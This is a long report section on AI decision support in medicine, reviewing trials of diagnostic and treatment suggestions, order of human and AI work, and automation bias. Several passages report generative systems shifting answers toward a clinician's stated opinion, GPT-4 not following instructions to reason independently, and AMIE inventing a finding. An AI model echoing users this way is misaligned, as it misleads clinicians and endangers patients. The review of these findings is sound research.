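Wrong suggestions did more harm in other studies. In the study of rare blood diseases, 28 doctors first gave a diagnosis, then saw the model's ten suggestions and then its reasoning. When the suggestions didn't include the right disease, the doctors' accuracy often stayed the same or fell. In the simulated consultations where the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it gave that answer 38.8% of the time, because some cases mislead both people and software. The difference of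 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm than the 55.8% figure, though it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

Good suggestions can help doctors a lot in diagnosing rare diseases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, had 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnose 40 cases and then review them again with a model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. But the study had no comparison group, and the doctors saw each case twice on the same day, so the second look may account for part of the improvement. The doctors also knew the cases were suitable for a test, whereas in a clinic the hard part is often suspecting a rare disease at all.

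The pooled effect of 0.22 is small. If doctors' scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a system's help would do better than about 59% of doctors without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.27, so the average is fairly precise, but the effect varied widely between specialties and models. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations. The first version of Tretow and colleagues' analysis found almost the same effect, 0.20, from about a third as many studies.

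### Forms of help between silence and a verdict

The trials mostly tested systems that name diagnoses, but a hospital can also use a system to help clinicians who make the diagnoses themselves.

One form is a list of dangerous conditions not to miss. For chest pain, it would include a heart attack, a lung clot and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The clinician should have a reason for dismissing each condition, however unlikely. This is useful because a ranked list can put a deadly but unlikely condition near the bottom or leave it out. The results from o1-preview are a reason not to rely on the model to write the list. For common complaints, senior clinicians can write it once, and the system can then search each patient's record for findings that bear on each condition. To limit needless tests, the list should also give the cheapest way to rule out each condition. For a lung clot,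 that is often a D-dimer test rather than a scan.

A second form is a set of questions still to ask. For the woman with chest pain, the system might suggest asking about recent surgery, long journeys and swelling in one leg. Only this form helps with a selective record, because the answers add information. Those three questions will still make any clinician think of a clot, but the clinician then has to find out whether the facts support it. Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant offered such questions alongside its diagnoses, and consultations took 10.7% longer. Their results can't show whether the questions or the diagnoses produced the gain.

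In the third form, the clinician chooses the hypotheses, and the software shows which findings support or count against each one without making a recommendation. Tim Miller, an Australian computer scientist (not the Miller who worked on INTERNIST-1), named this "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that giving people a recommendation and then explaining it encourages them either to accept it without much thought or to ignore it.

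If the clinician enters pneumonia, the system might list breathlessness and pain on breathing as evidence for it, and the lack of fever and cough as evidence against it. If she also enters a lung clot, it would count the operation as evidence for that. QMR's critiques already did much of this, but Miller's version puts more weight on comparing several hypotheses and on leaving the choice of hypotheses to the person. Because the person chooses, the system can't help with a disease that nobody has entered. A hospital could let the system add one or two hypotheses of its own after the clinician has finished entering hers.

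A generative system's answers tend to move towards the clinician's opinion, so a clinician who types "I think it's pneumonia, what's the evidence?" may get evidence skewed towards pneumonia. She can reduce this risk by entering several hypotheses without saying which she prefers, and asking for the strongest evidence against each.

Spitzer and colleagues tested some related forms of output with clinicians, although all of them named a diagnosis. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

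Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists were most likely to adopt it if they saw the ranked list, even though the list also gave four alternatives. They did so 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning.

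These differences are less clear than they look because the three kinds of output were not equally accurate. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step (four wrong), but its first choice on the ranked list was right on only 65% (seven wrong). Radiologists might have made some of the same seven mistakes unaided. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every form or wrong in every form, radiologists did about equally well with the list (96%) and with the reasoning (94%). A different analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

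A hospital shouldn't assume that explaining a proposed diagnosis makes it safe, because a persuasive explanation can also do harm. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

### Choosing a form for the situation

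Each doctor in these trials got the same form of help for every case, so the evidence for matching the form of help to the situation is indirect. But the arguments against proposing a diagnosis are stronger in some situations than in others, which is enough to suggest some defaults.

When a patient has a vague complaint such as tiredness or dizziness, the system should start with questions. The record still contains little information, most patients do not have a rare disease, and a list of diseases at this point would prompt many tests, few of which would find anything. Once the clinician has taken the history and formed a first opinion, the system can propose a short differential diagnosis with less risk.

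An emergency leaves little time for questions or for weighing ten possibilities. A short list of dangerous conditions is more useful, since the urgent decision is usually what to rule out or treat immediately. The *Science* study gives some reason to let the system propose more than that, because o1 had its largest lead at triage. But nobody in that experiment had to act on the lists, and a triage nurse with a queue of patients may not have time to question a wrong diagnosis. For now, a hospital could record the system's diagnoses at triage without showing them to staff, and later compare them with what the patients turned out to have.

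If the clinician already has a firm diagnosis, evidence against it is more useful than another suggested diagnosis. This is especially true when one doctor hands a patient over to another, because a diagnosis already in the record can discourage the second doctor from looking again. The system should first receive the patient's findings without the diagnosis, then list any that the diagnosis doesn't explain.

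The argument for a full ranked list is strongest when a case has stalled. The ordinary explanations have failed, so a rare disease is more likely than it was at the first visit, and more of the tests will be worth doing. The clinician has also formed and tested her own ideas, which makes her less likely to settle on the first diagnosis she reads. The patient who got worse after treatment for a lung clot was in this position. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the *Science* study, doubts that the model would have done as well with records from a month-long hospital stay, so for a long stay the clinician may need to select the findings herself. She should leave out her failed theories at first, because the system may repeat them.

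How much a ranked list of diagnoses helps also depends on the doctor's experience. A specialist in the disease may gain little from it, as in the study of rare blood diseases. A junior doctor, or a generalist far from any specialist, has more to gain but is also less likely to notice when the whole list is wrong. A hospital could show these doctors the list only with a clear route to a human second opinion, and require that opinion before any risky test or treatment based mainly on the system's suggestion.

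## Deciding what a generative system should contribute to treatment

A hospital could bar a generative system from proposing diagnoses but still ask it about treatment. The clinician would make the diagnosis and enter it, and the system would advise only on what to do next. Whether this protects patients depends on how far anyone can separate treatment advice from the diagnosis behind it.

### Why treatment might suit the system better

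One argument for the rule is that a clinician can check treatment advice against a guideline, and models find the right guideline more easily when the disease is already known. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, turned the disease summaries in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into thousands of written cases. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five summaries per case from a list of 354 titles. Its choices included the right summary for 97.3% of treatment cases, in which the doctor usually knows or suspects the disease. The figure was 56.1% for cases in which the symptoms could have come from many diseases.

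Another argument is that a checklist can catch omissions in a treatment plan. A plan may involve a dozen actions, and a busy clinician can forget to order a blood test or warn the patient when to come back. Leaving out an action the patient needed is called an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, which is recommending a harmful action. A clinician who sees a forgotten item on a list will often recognise at once that the patient needs it. A plan can also combine good ideas from the clinician and the system, whereas a disagreement about the diagnosis means choosing one answer over the other.

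However, Bergamaschi and colleagues also found that the models were weaker on treatment than on differential diagnosis. The strongest models came close to or passed 90% agreement with the reference work on differential diagnosis, but on treatment they more often left out a therapy for that type of patient or a safety check before a drug. Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Still, the better defence of the rule is that clinicians can check treatment advice more easily, since it would be hard to argue that models are better at treatment.

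### A sound plan for the wrong disease

The main objection is that all treatment advice assumes a diagnosis. Even a routine prescription renewal assumes that the patient still has the disease.

Suppose the record of the woman with chest pain doesn't mention her knee operation, and her clinician diagnoses pneumonia. The hospital lets the system advise only on treatment, so the clinician enters "pneumonia" and asks for a plan.

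The system's treatment plan is suitable for pneumonia but leaves a blood clot in the patient's lung untreated. The system recommends an antibiotic she can take at home, checks her record for a penicillin allergy, adjusts the dose to her kidney function and warns that one alternative would interact with her cholesterol drug. It also suggests a follow-up visit and lists the symptoms that should bring her back sooner. A pharmacist who compared this plan with the pneumonia guideline would find nothing wrong.

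The guideline check can't reveal the mistake, because every item is correct for the disease in the record. The care that went into the plan may even make the clinician less likely to question the diagnosis. In this case the wrong diagnosis leads to an omission, but it can also lead to harmful treatment. If a patient's pain comes from a tear in the aorta and the clinician diagnoses a clot, starting a blood thinner, which is the right advice for a clot, could be fatal.

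Suppose clinicians diagnose pneumonia in 1,000 patients, 950 of whom have it. They write a complete treatment plan for 60% of the 1,000 without the system and for 80% with it. Among the patients who have pneumonia, the number with a complete plan rises from 570 to 760. The other 50 patients gain nothing, but an auditor who only compares the plans with the pneumonia guideline will count 800 good ones, including 40 for patients who don't have pneumonia.

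The system would therefore help many patients, but a strict treatment-only rule would stop it from mentioning that this woman has no fever or cough. A better rule would let it criticise the clinician's diagnosis, as QMR did, without proposing one of its own. Before giving a plan, it could also ask about facts that would make the treatment dangerous.

### How often models leave out something important

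In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured how often a model's advice could harm a patient if a clinician followed it as a complete plan. They built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically, and altered details that could identify the patients. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding a past illness, which produced 1,000 variants.

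The researchers had eight language models suggest both good and bad actions for each case, then merged similar ones, which left 4,249 actions across the 100 cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant omitting it could. Ratings from 4 to 6 meant the balance of benefit and harm was uncertain. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

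The three physicians' ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time on actions they considered clearly right or wrong. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions agreed much less, perhaps partly because they had to accept or reject a whole prescription, while Wu and colleagues' raters judged one action at a time.

Wu and colleagues then tested 20 recent language models and four clinician-facing products that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the model, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four search-based products had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same.

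Severe errors of commission were less common, but one sample case illustrates them. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wished to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised another infusion, given more slowly and with drugs to dampen the reaction, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. Both models had her stated wish to continue, but no way to find out whether she would still want to after hearing how dangerous a second reaction might be.

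The researchers also scored an imaginary response that recommended nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, all through omission, so even the worst model did better. Wu and colleagues argue that a hospital has to consider the harm of leaving things as they are, especially where specialists are scarce. That is a fair point, but the patients behind these cases had a primary care doctor and a specialist who would reply, so physicians' performance on the same cases is a more useful comparison than doing nothing.

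Wu and colleagues warn that their grading was strict. The software that compared each answer with the physicians' list often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may leave out when answering a colleague's question, even though the instructions asked for them. The researchers suggest that the real error in such cases might be the clinician's, for treating the answer as complete. They also caution against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics. The same strictness applied to every model, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages.

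### The advice that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalists wrote management plans for the same cases. Each physician worked on six cases, two under each of three conditions. They could use ordinary references but no AI in the first condition, chat with GPT-5.4 in the second, and use anything they liked in the third. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue wouldn't favour one of them.

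Physicians scored higher under both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some didn't use the AI. Those who chatted with GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Physicians who actually used AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin, but this comparison isn't randomised. Physicians may have chosen to use AI on particular kinds of case, or those who used it may have been more skilled to begin with.

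The researchers also calculated what physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the advice GPT-5.4 had given them. At least in this calculation, the physicians and the model complement each other, and physicians don't have to work out who is right when the two differ.

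But the scoring method makes such a result likely. The score, called F1, combines the share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Wu and colleagues gave severe errors more weight, but a simpler version shows the effect. Suppose a case calls for ten actions, and the physician and the system each list some of them along with a few inappropriate ones.

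| Plan | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| System | 7 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Both lists combined | 9 | 3 | 0.82 |

The combined plan has the best score but also the most inappropriate actions. Combining lists can only reduce omissions, which were the main problem in this study. The raters also ignored cost, so an extra test lost points only if they thought it medically unjustified. The calculation is good evidence that physicians discarded useful advice, but it doesn't show that they should accept every suggestion.

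### A clinic that withheld the management plan

One clinic in Boston tried something close to the reverse of a treatment-only rule. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, an experimental system from Google, with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a typed chat while a physician watched. AMIE told the patient the possible diagnoses, and the doctor received them with the transcript. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the researchers didn't show it to the patient or the doctor. Patients who asked could still get suggestions for next steps to discuss with the doctor.

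The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, though three times they added or corrected something. Two patients didn't attend their appointments. For the other 98, a panel worked out the final diagnosis from their records eight weeks later. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), in the top three in 73 and first in 55.

The 90% figure probably slightly overstates AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the panel relied largely on the clinician's judgment. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced them. In the 46 cases with a confirming test, AMIE's accuracy tended to be somewhat lower but was still high.

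Physicians who didn't know the source of the plans then compared AMIE's with the doctors'. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the study was too small to establish that the two were equally good. They rated the doctors' plans more practical (*p* = 0.003) and more cost-effective (*p* = 0.004).

The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers think that this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diseases, which made its plans less practical and more expensive. If they are right, AMIE's weakness in planning came partly from uncertainty about the diagnosis. Access to medical records might reduce that uncertainty, but a record may not show what a patient can afford or whether she can get time off work for another test.

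### Trials of help with treatment

Goh and colleagues found no measurable benefit from GPT-4 in their diagnostic trial. They ran a second trial on management, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which randomly assigned 92 physicians to use ordinary references with or without GPT-4. Each physician answered open-ended questions about five written cases. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, experts developed the scoring rules through a Delphi process, in which a panel works towards agreement over several rounds.

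Barone and colleagues report that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about 119 seconds longer per case. That would add about 40 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 such cases. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time, since two more minutes of thought may help a physician remember more of what the case requires.

*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a statement from a hospital involved in the trial, describes the physicians with GPT-4 as making safer decisions. But all the decisions were about written cases, and no patient's treatment changed. Barone and colleagues warn against concluding from the two trials that GPT-4 generally helps more with management than with diagnosis, since the tasks, the information and the scoring all differed. One plausible reason GPT-4 helped more in the management trial is that a physician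 can add a good suggestion to a plan without giving up her own ideas.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each patient, one with help from a version of AMIE and one without. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

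| Subspecialists' judgment | With AMIE | Without AMIE | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the whole assessment | 46.7% | 32.7% | 0.02 |
| Preferred the management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% | 0.008 |
| Found a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% | 0.033 |
| Found important content missing | 17.8% | 37.4% | 0.0021 |

Subspecialists had no preference between the two groups' diagnoses. AMIE's benefit was in management and further testing, which gives some support for concentrating on treatment. The largest difference was in missing content. Unnecessary content did not increase significantly, though some subspecialists complained about excessive detail and diagnostic overreach in the AMIE-assisted assessments.

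The cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases and slowed them down in 18.7%. These are their own estimates, so the study doesn't contradict the longer times that Goh and colleagues measured. A complicated heart patient also has many test reports, and a system that summarises them can save more time than one that comments on a short written case.

In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a probable hallucination, or invented statement, that mattered clinically. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that one of two measurements of the heart's pumping strength must be wrong. Both were right, but the patient had been treated between the tests, and AMIE didn't have the dates. This kind of error is dangerous in a treatment tool because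 it can hide that a treatment has worked.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found a larger improvement when they had nine primary care doctors write plans for 200 cases and then revise them after seeing a model's recommendations. The share of plans that agreed with the reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and on specialist cases it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Only 3.0% of plans got worse. But no comparison group revised its plans without AI, so part of the gain may come from a second look. The researchers acknowledge that long, checklist-style plans can score higher under their grading. They cite work by Aran and colleagues in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost.

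None of these studies measured whether better plans made patients healthier. A later trial in Kenya found better treatment plans but no significant reduction in treatment failure.

### Dividing up the treatment plan

The best-supported use of the system is to check a treatment plan for omissions. The clinician can write the plan first, and the system can then list what might be missing, starting with the omissions that would do the most harm. The system should give a reason for each item and mark whether it is needed today. This helps the clinician follow good advice without ordering every test on a long list. The clinician should still decide on tests and referrals, because models tend to suggest too many and the usual scoring methods rarely penalise them for it.

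Software is also well suited to checking drug interactions, which requires many routine comparisons. A patient on ten drugs has 45 possible pairs, too many for a clinician to check from memory. An ordinary interaction database can check known pairs, and a generative system can search the notes for drugs missing from the official medication list. Someone still has to ask the patient what she actually takes, including anything she buys without a prescription.

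A guideline check works best when the hospital supplies the right text. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with BMJ Best Practice on 83.1% of Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases with no reference text, and on 96.2% when given exactly the relevant excerpt. Whole documents helped less than excerpts, apparently because they contained advice for other kinds of patients. An outdated edition, or one from the wrong region, made every model do worse than it had with no text. A hospital that wants a reliable guideline check therefore needs someone to keep its reference texts current and suited to local practice.

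The clinician should remain responsible for the diagnosis behind the treatment plan, and should reconsider that diagnosis if the treatment doesn't work. She also has to decide what can wait and what is feasible. A system can flag a problem in the record, such as arthritis in a patient who would have to inject insulin, but it can't determine from the record whether a neighbour would help with the injections.

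When several treatments are reasonable, the system can compare their benefits, risks and practical demands, but the choice depends on what the patient wants. If the woman with the clot has a mild case, the system can list what must be in place before she can go home early, but she and her clinician still have to decide whether she does.

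## Choosing who goes first and keeping the review effective

A clinician can go first by writing a treatment plan and then asking an AI system what is missing. A hospital could also let the system go first, or keep the two answers separate until both are complete. The choice affects how long each case takes and which errors the clinician's review is likely to miss.

### Four orders of work

| Order | Cost in time | Error it invites |
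|---|---|---|
| AI first | Least, if the clinician only has to check the answer | She accepts a wrong answer, or stops looking once she has read it |
| Clinician first | A full unaided assessment, then a second pass | She defends her first answer against good advice |
| Both independently, then compared | A full unaided assessment, plus time to settle disagreements | Both make the same mistake, and their agreement hides it |
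| Background checker that alerts her only when it disagrees | Almost none until an alert appears | She takes silence as approval, or dismisses alerts by habit |

Letting the AI go first makes most sense when minutes matter. In stroke care, as University of Edinburgh researcher Luciana D'Adderio describes it, software analyses a brain scan immediately and sends possible diagnoses to the whole team, who work backwards from the suggestions to check them. If an artery in the brain is blocked, a faster start can prevent disability or death, so some false alarms are acceptable. The danger is anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to bias later judgments towards it. A doctor who has already read "no blockage" may search the scan less carefully.

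If the clinician goes first, she forms her opinion without the AI tool's influence. But she may then be reluctant to give it up, and a generative system that is given her opinion tends to shift its answer towards it.

Independent judgments avoid both kinds of influence, as long as someone keeps the answers separate. With software as the second reader, most of the extra time is spent on disagreements, which occurred on 240 of the 1,000 scans in the earlier example. On another 80 scans, the clinician and the tool agreed but were both wrong, so comparing their answers would not reveal the errors.

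A background checker would interrupt the clinician on the same 240 scans and stay silent on the other 760. The clinician's reading is wrong on 80 of those 760, so taking silence as confirmation would be a mistake about one time in ten. The "safety net" in the German PRAIM study was such a checker, limited to scans with very high scores. Radiologists dismissed many of its alerts, but some of those they acted on led to cancer diagnoses. The Kenyan trial tested red alerts in ordinary clinics.

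### A randomised comparison of two orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared AI-first and clinician-first work. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table, and comment on the evidence for each.

Seventy American doctors took part, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training. They had an hour for up to six written cases. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted each case into the AI system and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. The 43 in the clinician-first group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers.

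| Condition | Average score | Gain over ordinary references (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Clinician first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | – |

The 90% that the paper's abstract gives for GPT-4 alone seems to be the median (89.5%) rather than the average. The figure comes from only 30 answers, and the difference between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant. The trial suggests that doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but it provides no evidence that they did better than GPT-4 alone.

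The 75% is the clinician-first group's score on their own initial answers, so their gain of 6.8 points includes any improvement they would have made by simply looking again. The AI-first doctors had no earlier answer to revisit, which makes their gain a little more convincing, although it depends on a comparison between different doctors.

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the clinician-first group, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for AI-first work. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result is suggestive but too weak to base a policy on. In the clinician-first group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after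 doctors saw the AI's answer and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total).

AI-first cases took 631 seconds on average and clinician-first cases 688. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant.

The system's second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes part of the instructions, which required GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that it had not done this, and checked a sample of 58 cases. GPT-4's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen a doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, full overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

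Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. In the clinician-first group, some of that confidence may have come from reading their own diagnoses back.

In one group the doctors saw the AI's answer first, and in the other the AI received the doctors' answers, so the trial did not test two independent judgments. A hospital could keep the judgments independent by giving the AI only the case information and withholding its answer until the clinician has entered her own. That would also save time, because the AI could work while she examines the patient.

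Goh and colleagues had found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their own result to the structured design. That may explain the difference, but the doctors' experience with AI could also account for some of it, since 32% of doctors in the Goh trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett trial. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to the structured or the ordinary version.

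### Serial and concurrent use in endocrinology

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice on 82 difficult endocrinology cases, using PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's answer available from the start.

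PULSE's own first choice was correct in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Huang and colleagues report, and each range gives the lowest and highest values among the doctors.

| | Serial | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first choice correct | 47.6% to 56.1% | 45.1% to 62.2% |
| Doctor right on the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |
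| Doctor wrong on the 47 cases that PULSE got right | 4 to 10 | 6 to 20 |

Both groups did much better than the five serial specialists' unaided average of 34.6%. But the serial specialists made almost the same errors as PULSE. They followed it when it was right and rarely avoided its mistakes. The concurrent doctors disagreed with it more often, which helped in some cases but not in others.

The serial specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors, and Huang and colleagues report that corrections outweighed harmful changes for all five. They plot the harmful changes on a chart without stating a figure, but we can calculate a minimum from their other results. The five specialists began with 142 correct answers in 410 attempts. Correcting at least 35.4% of the other 268 would have brought them to at least 237, but they finished with no more than 223, so at least 14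 of the initially correct answers, about one in ten, must have become wrong.

The doctors who committed to an answer first ended up closer to the AI, which is the opposite of what anchoring would predict. One possible reason is that a doctor who is still unsure after finishing a hard case can do little with a confident answer from the AI but accept it. The study can't establish this, because the researchers did not randomly assign the 11 doctors to the two orders, the concurrent group included less experienced doctors, and a language model did the grading. Like the trial by Everett and colleagues, the study gives no good reason to expect a large difference in average accuracy between the orders.

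### The case for separate roles

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, argue that hospitals should stop asking a radiologist and an AI tool to judge the same scan. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Rajpurkar says radiologists don't know when to trust the tool and when to trust themselves, so they disregard it in some cases and rely on it too much in others. Giving the radiologist and the tool separate jobs would remove the need to decide which to trust.

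Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the AI prepares the background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. A hospital could also change its arrangement to suit the circumstances. For example, a trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when residents are learning.

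The Stanford X-ray experiment supports part of this argument, since its researchers calculated that few X-rays should go to both the tool and the radiologist. But even with separate roles, the radiologist still depends on the tool. If an AI summarizes a breathless woman's history before her scan and leaves out her knee operation, the radiologist sees nothing to question and may never learn of the operation. Someone would have to check the summary against the record, which would take up much of the time the summary saved.

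With separation, clinicians also lose the chance to catch the tool's errors. In the example of 1,000 scans, catching them could yield up to 70 more correct answers. The actual loss depends on how often the hospital's clinicians make the right corrections. A rule that sends each case to the right reader also needs a score that reflects the tool's reliability, which some predictive tools and most generative systems lack.

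Rajpurkar and Topol reject complete automation and expect hospitals to end up with hybrids. They ask for pilot programmes to test their proposal by measuring accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a radiologist can check at a glance, such as a draft report of her own findings, and weaker where the AI selects what she sees.

### How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

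In every order except full separation, safety depends on the clinician noticing when the tool is wrong. Automation bias, which predates language models, makes this less likely. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of software that wrongly read electrocardiograms as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

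Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect with planted errors. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

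When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Part of the fall reflects the loss of good help, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. Tools on the market may be wrong less often than this invented one. Rarer errors do less total harm but also give radiologists less reason to stay alert, so the overall effect is unclear.

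*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On the scans with false marks, the share of "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and didn't change among very experienced readers. With so few readers, the study can't show that experts are immune to automation bias, especially since it affected experts in the mammography experiment.

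Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians spot a faulty tool. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. An AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

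The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps for the biased models highlighted bones instead of lungs, which should have revealed the bias, but they did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

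A heatmap can show that a model focused on a bone, but the clinician has to work out why that is a problem. A language model states its reasons in words, which might be easier to judge. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

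Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These figures are averages over all six cases. If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read a wrong answer was probably larger.

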